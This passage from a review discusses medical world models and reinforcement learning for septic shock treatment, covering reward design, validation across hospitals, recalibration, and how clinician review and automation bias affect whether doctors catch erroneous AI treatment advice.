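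*medDreamer* (2025), whose encoder design Wu and colleagues followed, plans in latent space without a language model. It first learns a policy from real patient histories, then refines it on a mixture of real and simulated ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the results as relative mortality reductions of 20.9% for sepsis and 16.0% for mechanical ventilation. These are estimates from stored records, and no patient was treated on medDreamer's recommendations. If 20% of sepsis patients died under their doctors' care, the predicted mortality under medDreamer would be about 16%.

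### Choosing what to reward

Even with a perfect simulator, the best plan depends on what the developers reward. Take three hypothetical plans for patients like the man in septic shock:

| Plan | Deaths within 28 days | Average organ-failure score of those alive at 48 hours | Hours on a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 7 | 40 |
| B | 27% | 5 | 60 |
| C | 28% | 8 | 15 |

A reward for survival selects plan A, one for organ function selects B, and one for low treatment burden selects C.

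Most patients care most about survival, but the planner receives this result only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of many decisions helped. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician's reward to include short-term goals such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, in past trials, treatments that improved such measurements had sometimes worsened survival. Average organ-failure scores can also improve when the sickest patients die, if the average covers only survivors. If two of ten patients score 14 and the rest score 6, the average is 7.6. If those two die, it improves to 6.

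SepsisAgent's reward adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death and 10 for breaking a treatment guideline. It also subtracts about 1.5 points when lactate rises by 1 mmol/L, three times the penalty for a four-point rise in the organ-failure score. Few doctors would weigh the two that way, and this weighting could affect which treatments the planner learns to recommend.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, also raises the score of a plan that delays death without preventing it. With the 5% discount per four-hour step that Gottesman and colleagues used, a death after 24 hours scores −74 and a death after 72 hours scores −40, so a two-day delay gains 34 points.

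These choices can affect whether a policy appears to outperform clinicians. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies trained with seven different rewards. Estimated mortality under these policies ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that off-policy values are not directly comparable when each policy has its own reward. It instead tests whether patients did better when their doctors' choices were closer to the policy's. The outcomes include treatment burden, measured as average fluid and vasopressor doses. This test can be confounded in the same way as the AI Clinician's mortality comparison. It can also be circular for treatment burden, because a policy that recommends very little treatment will always disagree most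 with the doctors who gave the most.

A policy's recommendations also depend on which treatments it can choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy control only intubation, it intubated far more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to respond to a deteriorating patient. The overuse disappeared once the policy could also give fluid and vasopressors. A septic shock tool that can recommend only fluid or norepinephrine may recommend one of them for a patient who needs surgery, so it should also be able to recommend neither and flag the case for a doctor's review.

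## Checking other hospitals, patient groups and later years

A plan's estimated benefit describes the hospital that supplied the records. For Clin-JEPA, EHRWorld, SepsisAgent and the AI Clinician, that is the same hospital in Boston. Elsewhere, or a few years later, four things can differ:

| What differs | Example in septic shock | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | More of them have cancer or kidney failure | The model meets more patients of kinds it has rarely seen |
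| How outcomes depend on the patient's state | More infections resist the usual antibiotics | Predictions are wrong even for familiar-looking patients |
| Measurement and recording | Nurses chart norepinephrine as tartrate, or measure everyone's lactate every four hours | The same patient produces a different input |
| Treatment | Doctors start norepinephrine an hour earlier | Forecasts under usual care are wrong, but the drug's effect is unchanged |

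A model's overall error may be higher at another hospital because its forecasts are worse there or because the hospital has more patients who are hard to forecast, and the overall figure alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model's blood-pressure forecasts are off by an average of 5 mmHg for stable patients and 12 mmHg for deteriorating ones. Its average error would be 6.4 mmHg at a hospital where 20% of patients are deteriorating and 9.2 mmHg at one where 60% are, even though it is just as accurate for each kind of patient.

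Researchers can separate a different mix of patients from the other causes by scoring how closely each new patient resembles the development patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Houterman, 2026) did this with autoencoders and grouped patients by similarity. In several settings, a model that seemed to perform badly at the new site performed as well in some of these groups as it had in the development patients. If a model performs badly even for patients who closely resemble the development patients, the cause is probably one of the other three.

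### When doctors treat differently

A forecast under usual care averages over the treatments that doctors are likely to give:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a),

where π(a | sₜ) is the chance that doctors choose treatment a for a patient in state sₜ. Suppose that patients like the man in septic shock have a 90% chance of a mean pressure above 65 mmHg six hours later if they get norepinephrine now, and a 50% chance if they don't. At a hospital where 80% of them get it, the correct forecast is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. At a hospital where 30% get it, the correct forecast is 62%. A forecasting model that was perfect at the first hospital would be 20 points too optimistic at the second. A model that had correctly learned the 90% and the 50% would be right at both.

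This is the main reason to prefer a treatment-conditioned model, but the advantage disappears if the model has learned a confounded effect. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, a model that ignored severity predicted mortality of 33.6% with the drug and 18% without it, and both figures matched the records. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients, but its doctors give the drug to half of the severely ill patients and half of the others. Mortality there is 24% with the drug and 30% without it, so the model's predictions are about 10 points too high with the drug and 12 points too low without it. A model that accounted for severity would still predict mortality correctly at the second hospital.

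Testing a model at a hospital with different prescribing habits can reveal confounding that no test of its forecasts at the original hospital would. Developers should look for such a hospital and report how often its doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. If doctors at both hospitals reserve a drug for the same kind of patient, a confounded model may pass at both.

### Building in the direction of drug effects

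The apparent size of a drug's effect in the records depends on how doctors dose it, but the direction of the effect is known from pharmacology and should be the same everywhere. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, built PhysioWorld, an intensive care model, on this idea. They wrote 70 rules for the direction of 28 drugs' effects. For example, norepinephrine raises mean blood pressure and propofol lowers it.

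At each step, PhysioWorld runs its transition model twice, once with the recorded doses and once with those doses set to zero. The difference y is the predicted effect of the drugs on a vital sign. The software then replaces it with

σ × max(σy, 0),

where σ is +1 if the drugs should raise the vital sign and −1 if they should lower it. If norepinephrine is the only drug running and the model predicts that it lowers mean pressure, the effect becomes zero. A predicted rise stays as it is, so the data still determine its size. The correction goes back into the latent state and carries over to later steps. When two drugs pull in opposite directions, as norepinephrine and propofol do, the software imposes nothing. Together with gaps in the rules, this meant that they applied to only 13% of the readings used for scoring.

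Xu and colleagues tested five kinds of shift in MIMIC-IV: age, disease, calendar period, vasopressor dose and sedative dose. They trained each model on one group of patients, such as those with the lowest quarter of vasopressor doses, and tested it on the others. Models that learned only from data generally did worst when the doses differed. With a shift in vasopressor dose, the forecasting network PatchTST had an average error of 12.15 across nine vital signs, worse than the 10.83 from assuming nothing would change. PhysioWorld's error was 9.42.

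The researchers then changed the rules and kept the rest of the method the same. Skill is the fraction by which a model's error is smaller than the error of a forecast that assumes no change.

| Rules | Skill on shifted data |
|---|---|
| All 70 correct | 0.198 |
| A quarter reversed | 0.121 |
| No rules | 0.053 |
| Half reversed | 0.024 |
| Directions estimated from the records | 0.005 |
| All reversed | −0.058 |

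Reversing the pharmacological rules made the forecasts worse than having no rules, which is good evidence that the pharmacology itself improved them. The directions estimated from the records were right for only 48% of the 70 pairs, about what guessing would give.

The dose test only partly resembles a change of hospital. Within one hospital, the patients on the highest doses are mostly the sickest, so the dose groups differ in severity as well as treatment. The researchers also applied the rules to surgical data from Seoul, but they trained and tested a separate model there, so they did not test whether a trained model works in another country. A simpler version that corrected only the final prediction did almost as well as the full version, with an error of 9.65 under the vasopressor shift. In the four other patient groups, the difference between the two versions could have been chance.

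The rule that a fluid bolus raises mean pressure bears directly on the septic shock decision. The model can still learn that fluid has no effect in some patients, because the rule allows an effect of zero. But the rule doesn't help identify those patients, and none of the 70 rules covers fluid on the lungs or survival.

### The order of the checks

Developers would normally start with the tests that leave the model unchanged and adjust it only after seeing how it fails.

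| Step | What speaks for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen external validation: run the unchanged model at other hospitals | Closest to what a new hospital would experience | Problems at hospitals unlike those tested |
| Temporal validation: run it on later patients | Cheap, and it picks up changes in drugs and protocols | Habits that the hospital has kept |
| Subgroup tests: report results for groups chosen in advance | Finds failures that an average hides | Failures in groups too small to measure |
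| Simulated stress tests: alter one feature of the records | Isolates a cause without needing another hospital | Changes that nobody thought of |
| Local recalibration: adjust the predicted probabilities | Needs only a few hundred patients | Errors in how the model ranks patients or responds to treatment |
| Local retraining: refit the model | Can correct those errors | Confounding in the local records |

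A frozen model must have fixed data preparation, calibration and abstention thresholds, as well as fixed network weights. If developers adjust any of these using a new hospital's outcomes, that hospital's data become part of the development data.

### Frozen tests and refitted models

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest frozen test of a related model. The model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's past diagnoses to simulate future ones for up to 20 years. The researchers trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and applied it unchanged to the records of 1.93 million Danes. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for later years in UK Biobank, even though the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or alcohol.

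That is a small drop for a move to another country's health system. But AUROC does not measure whether the predicted rates were right for Danes. Delphi-2M also has no treatment input, so the test supports only its use for forecasting. The model had also learned some features of British record-keeping. Some participants' hospital records were missing, and for diseases found only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had another hospital entry than in people who had none. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading the learned patterns as causes.

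*PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient world model developed on the Boston data. For each of three external datasets, the team trained the model afresh instead of testing the Boston model unchanged. They left its treatment input empty because none of the datasets supplied verified treatment records in a usable form. The AUROCs were 0.79 on ALOTT, a database of bedside monitoring; 0.67 on VitalDB, the surgical data from Seoul; and 0.68 on MC-MED, from an emergency department. These results show that the design can be refitted to other kinds of data, but they do not show how the Boston model would perform elsewhere or whether its treatment effects would hold.

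Kan and colleagues also froze a model trained on MIMIC-III and fitted a 56-parameter correction to 328 examples from MIMIC-IV. The corrected model had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for a version trained on MIMIC-IV. The two databases come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so this transfer is easier than most.

Calibration often deteriorates when a model moves. A common measure is the slope β in

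log-odds(observed risk) = α + β × log-odds(predicted risk).

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. *COMBIO* (2026) derived formulas that predict risk from routine blood tests in MIMIC-IV and applied them unchanged to eICU, a database covering about 200 US hospitals. The slopes were 0.69 for death and 0.70 for sepsis. If α is zero, a slope of 0.69 means patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 18%, and those with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 72%.

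A model that passes at one more hospital may have passed only because that hospital is similar to the first, so three deliberately different hospitals would be a better test than ten similar ones. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that, in six groups of surgical patients, calibration worsened as the new patients and their outcomes became less like the original ones.

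### Later years and other measuring habits

A model can do well on later patients at its own hospital and still depend on practices specific to that hospital. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. The models were trained on 7,762 Boston patients, then tested unchanged on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. The table gives the AUROC as the models received more information.

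| Information | Later Boston patients | Patients in eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Also how the values changed over 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Also when and how often staff measured them | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Including how measurements changed over time improved predictions everywhere. Adding their timing and frequency helped in Boston but not elsewhere, and made predictions slightly worse when every eICU hospital was weighted equally. A developer who had tested only on later Boston patients would have kept timing and frequency in the model. When Pike trained on eICU instead, they helped both in Boston and at eICU hospitals left out of training, perhaps because the training data covered many hospitals' measurement habits.

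Temporal validation can also reveal poor calibration, which AUROC does not measure. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) took a model fitted to participants from the first phase of a long-running study and applied it to people from later phases. The model still ranked people well, but its calibration slope was 2.06, which means its predicted risks were spread far too narrowly. If the intercept α were zero, a predicted risk of 70% would correspond to a true risk of 85%.

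For the septic shock tool, the later test period should include a real change in treatment if possible. If doctors started norepinephrine earlier after reading the ARISE FLUIDS results, the tool's accuracy could be compared in patients treated before and after that change. The forecast under usual care should become less accurate, while the predictions for each specified strategy should stay about as accurate.

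### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known model to fail external validation in this area is a sepsis risk score from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold the researchers examined.

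*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the same version gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which depend on how readily local doctors suspect an infection.

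Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

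Local training did not make the scores comparable across hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at Michigan and 25% at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

### Groups that an average hides

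In another test, the new version performed much worse among the patients who had most of the sepsis cases than it did overall. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 encounters in their own Massachusetts health system and ran it without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 later encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases.

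The overall figure was higher mainly because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below the sick ones. That ranking doesn't help a doctor decide about someone already ill enough to admit. The septic shock tool's developers should therefore calculate their main results only in patients who meet the entry criteria.

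A tool can also help most patients and harm a few. Suppose that following its advice lowers mortality by two percentage points in 950 patients and raises it by ten points in 50 who are on dialysis. That means 19 fewer deaths in the first group and five more in the second. Overall mortality falls, so the average doesn't show the harm to dialysis patients.

Testing might not reveal the harm either. If 30% of dialysis patients normally die, the observed rate among 50 of them could differ from the true rate by 13 percentage points through chance. With 500 patients, the margin would be about four points. Finding no significant difference in a group of 50 is therefore only weak evidence that the tool is safe for that group. Developers should choose the groups before testing, based on where the treatment might work differently, and publish the number of patients and the uncertainty for each. For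 septic shock, the groups would include patients with heart failure, kidney failure or cancer, and patients grouped by age, sex and ethnicity. If the data cannot rule out serious harm in a group, the tool should abstain for those patients until there is more evidence.

### Stress tests and unfamiliar patients

In a stress test, developers change test patients' records in one specific way and rerun the frozen model. Pike compared removing the last 12 hours of measurements with removing the same number at random. Losing the recent data raised the prediction error more than four times as much in the model that used measurement patterns as in the one that used only the values and how they changed over time. For the septic shock tool, the developers could delay lactate results by two hours, replace arterial pressures with occasional cuff readings, or double the charted norepinephrine dose to imitate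 doses recorded as the tartrate salt.

They can also simulate a change in prescribing by weighting the test patients as in off-policy evaluation, with the new prescribing habits as the target policy.

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to warn staff, while the model is in use, about patients unlike those in the training data. A detector might measure the distance from the patient's latent state to those of the nearest training patients, or how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the record. It can flag a child in an adult unit or a blood pressure of 700.

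A detector of unusual inputs will miss many of the shifts that matter most here. A norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, recorded as 0.2 because the hospital charts the tartrate salt, looks like an ordinary higher dose. If local infections have become resistant to antibiotics, or local doctors use a drug differently, each patient's record can look normal even though the prediction is wrong. A detector that checks state and treatment separately will miss unusual combinations of the two, and one that works on latent states cannot detect shifts in information that the encoder has discarded.

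During a rollout, a simulated patient may look more typical with every step, even as the simulation moves away from what would really happen, because a transition model learns to produce states like those in its training data. Conformal ranges don't solve this either, because they depend on new patients resembling the calibration patients. Developers need local outcomes to detect a change in how patients' states relate to their outcomes, and they need to compare local treatment rates to detect a change in practice.

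### Recalibrating or retraining

If a model ranks local patients well but its probabilities are off, recalibration is usually the first thing to try. Simple recalibration methods have few numbers to fit, so a modest sample is enough. In the Alzheimer's study, the calibration slope after Platt scaling was compatible with 1. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a series of steps, produced a slope of 0.14 when fitted to 205 people, far worse than no correction.

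Recalibration can also widen forecast ranges that are too narrow. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze a model trained on MIMIC-IV and adjusted its outputs using separate patients from the same database. Before the adjustment, ranges meant to contain 80% of values after 72 hours contained 65.5%. Afterwards, they contained 81.4%. But the recalibrated model's 14-day rollouts still put 44% of patients on breathing support, compared with 30% in reality. Adjusting individual predictions did not correct how the simulated patients changed over time.

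Correcting each treatment's predictions separately can make an ineffective drug look beneficial. In the earlier frailty example, the drug has no effect, and a correct model predicts 42% mortality with or without it. Recalibrating the predictions separately to local outcomes would change them to 40% with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug would appear to reduce mortality. A single correction for both treatments would keep the two predictions equal.

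Retraining makes sense when the model ranks patients badly or predicts the wrong response to treatment, and the hospital has enough data. But the retrained model can learn local reasons for giving or withholding a drug, which can bias its estimates of the drug's effect. Developers also have to repeat the tests of both accuracy and treatment effects, because retraining produces a new model. A small hospital may do better to keep the original model for the patients in whom it works and not use it for the rest.

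### After the tool starts to influence treatment

Once doctors act on a tool's predictions, those predictions influence the outcomes used to judge the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients after deployment and still have good discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk.

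Suppose a score divides 100 patients into a high-risk and a low-risk half. At first, everyone gets full treatment, and 20 of the high-risk patients and five of the others die. Doctors might react to the score by withholding treatment from high-risk patients as futile, or by treating them sooner:

| Use of the score | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.70 |
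| Doctors withhold treatment from high-risk patients | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.77 |
| Doctors treat high-risk patients sooner | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.50 |

The AUROC improves in the second row even though ten more patients die. In the third row, the score has saved 15 lives, but its AUROC makes it appear worthless. Routine monitoring after release would therefore mislead a hospital if it tracked only discrimination.

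Calibration is more informative here, because the score predicted 40% mortality for the high-risk group and 60% died. But the gap could also have arisen because the patients were sicker. If the developers retrain the model on the new data, it will predict 60%, and doctors will have even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes, so good calibration throughout is no evidence of benefit.

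A treatment-conditioned model is partly protected when its advice changes how doctors treat patients. If it correctly predicts 40% mortality with full treatment and 60% without it, both predictions remain true whichever treatment doctors choose. But the new records may no longer contain the patients needed to check them. If the septic shock tool recommends norepinephrine for 500 patients and doctors follow the advice in 98% of cases, only ten patients get more fluid first. Those ten are unlikely to be typical, since their doctors probably saw some reason to overrule the tool.

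The hospital should record what the tool recommended, whether the doctor saw it, what the doctor did and why. If an ethics committee agreed, hiding the recommendation from doctors for a randomly chosen share of patients would allow a fair comparison with patients whose doctors could see it.

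## Designing clinician review that catches errors

Even a tool that passes every test will sometimes recommend the wrong treatment. Developers usually rely on a doctor to notice, which protects patients only from the mistakes that the doctor can see. Fan and colleagues call the most advanced capability of medical world models "clinician-supervised planning". *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* leaves treatment decisions under "clinician oversight and responsibility", although it tests its system only on stored records.

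### What a doctor can check

The doctor treating the man in septic shock can compare the tool's inputs with the patient and his chart. The lactate may be out of date, or the norepinephrine dose may refer to the tartrate salt. The doctor may know that the patient has heart failure, or that his family has asked staff not to escalate his care. The doctor can also reject an impossible output, such as the liver enzyme level of −10.7 in SepsisAgent's simulated patient.

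Software can catch some of these problems before a doctor reviews them. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation in its assessment of the AI Clinician. If developers write such hazards as automatic rules, doctors can focus on what only someone at the bedside would know.

The predicted effect of a treatment is much harder to check. A doctor cannot read a latent state. If the tool predicts 25% mortality with norepinephrine and 30% with more fluid, the doctor cannot tell at the bedside whether that difference is real or comes from confounding.

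Experience hardly helps a doctor judge the survival comparison, because the doctor never sees the outcome of the treatment the patient did not get. A doctor who gave norepinephrine to 50 such patients would expect 12 or 13 deaths if the prediction were right and 15 if the drug made no difference, a difference too small to notice. The doctor does see whether the blood-pressure forecasts come true and, if they usually do, may start to trust the survival comparison too, even though accurate forecasts are no evidence for it.

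### When review reduces errors

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The doctors who review them catch 60% of the wrong ones but also override 15% of the right ones:

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong recommendations | 40 | 60 |
| 900 right recommendations | 765 | 135 |

Forty errors remain, and the overrides add as many as 135 new ones. The total could reach 175, compared with 100 if the hospital had followed every recommendation.

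That is the worst case, because the doctor's alternative may be just as good. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that doctors catch, f the share of right ones they override, and h the share of those overrides that make treatment worse, review reduces errors when

c × e > h × f × (1 − e).

This assumes that doctors replace every wrong recommendation they catch with a right one. In the example, review helps if fewer than 44% of the 135 overrides make treatment worse.

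A hospital cannot judge its reviewers by how often they override recommendations. The doctors in this example overrode 19.5% of them and caught 60 of the 100 wrong ones, but doctors who overrode the same share at random would catch only about 20. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists several signs of excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than it is right. These doctors do not show that sign, since they accepted 80.5% of the advice from a tool that is right 90% of the time, but they still missed 40 errors.

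The hospital needs to know c and f separately. It can't get them from ordinary records, which do not show which recommendations were wrong, so researchers plant errors and see which clinicians catch them.

### How intensive care doctors respond to treatment advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors on 16 written cases each. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a list of the variables that had influenced them most. The AI Clinician's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Adding the explanation made almost no difference. The experiment shows that doctors respond to the advice, but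 it can't show whether they prescribed better doses, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 38 doctors would notice dangerous advice. The doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses before and after seeing advice that the researchers had written in the style of a tool like the AI Clinician. The researchers deliberately made the advice unsafe for two of the patients. They then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

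The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for senior help also count as catches, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%, although no senior doctor reviewed the cases. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried to persuade the doctor to accept the unsafe dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

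These results are fairly encouraging, but the errors were easy to catch. The unsafe advice involved extreme doses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively. Advice to give another litre of fluid when norepinephrine would be slightly better looks like ordinary care, so doctors would probably stop it much less often.

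The 29% rate of stopping safe recommendations matters too. If 10% of a tool's recommendations were unsafe, doctors with these rates would stop 83 unsafe and 261 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Stopping many of the 261 would do no harm, since the doctor's own dose might be equally safe, but the hospital would lose most of the benefit of any advice that was better than usual care.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied less obvious errors. Its model, trained on MIMIC-IV, finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 held-out patients, the model's policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment, but this advantage disappeared in patients with many abnormal results or widely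 differing treatment options.

The researchers then chose six complex cases and asked 228 US critical care doctors to each treat four to six of them. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice. Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, where they saw none.

| What the doctor saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
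|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They often moved towards it without copying it, for example by accepting the fluid but changing the vasopressor. Several wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. However, the only statistically clear difference between the groups was that doctors who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw a list of options to avoid. None of the three designs was clearly better than no advice.

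Some doctors followed bad advice. The share choosing exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The specialists' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because if a model recommended a better treatment that specialists did not yet believe in, this experiment would count its advice as wrong.

### Automation bias

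Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice when it is wrong. It is easier to measure in diagnosis than in treatment decisions, because researchers know the right diagnosis. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

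Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

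Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so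 it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect AI recommendations but still accepted half of them. A hospital should therefore measure what its staff do with AI advice rather than rely on a survey of how much they trust it.

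Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

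Review seems to work best when the doctor can check the advice against a source. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses of AMIE, a medical language model. They usually spotted these, and the doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. A typical hallucination was a feature that the heart scan report did not mention, which a cardiologist could confirm by reading the report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify, and simulated treatment effects are among the hardest kinds of medical advice to verify.

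### Explanations and confidence signals

Evidence that explanations help doctors find AI errors is mixed. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from those errors in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward looked. They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. How useful doctors found an explanation was not correlated with how much they looked at it.

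Some explanations from language models have made radiologists more accurate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step against the scan, but an explanation of a treatment comparison offers less to check. For example, norepinephrine will raise a patient's blood pressure, but that does not show that he is more likely to survive.

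A warning about the particular case may help clinicians more than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which included planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light with a score for each answer, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two signals together, so the gain could have come from either.

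A traffic light for the septic shock tool would need a similarly independent source, not an ensemble trained on the same records, because a green light on a wrong recommendation could well be worse than no light.

### Comparing review designs

The table lists the main options for the septic shock tool.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The doctor chooses a treatment before seeing the advice | Festor and colleagues used this order but did not compare it with showing the advice first |
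| Simulated courses side by side, with their uncertainty | A proposal; Sivaraman and colleagues tested lists of options without simulated courses |
| Similar real patients | Doctors in the eye-tracking study gave a related explanation a low rating |
| A required reason for each override | A proposal |
| A second doctor | Doctors asked for one in the simulated ward, but the experiment did not include the second opinion |
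| Abstention, with handover to a senior doctor | A strategy of withholding some advice reduced automation bias; the handover is a proposal |

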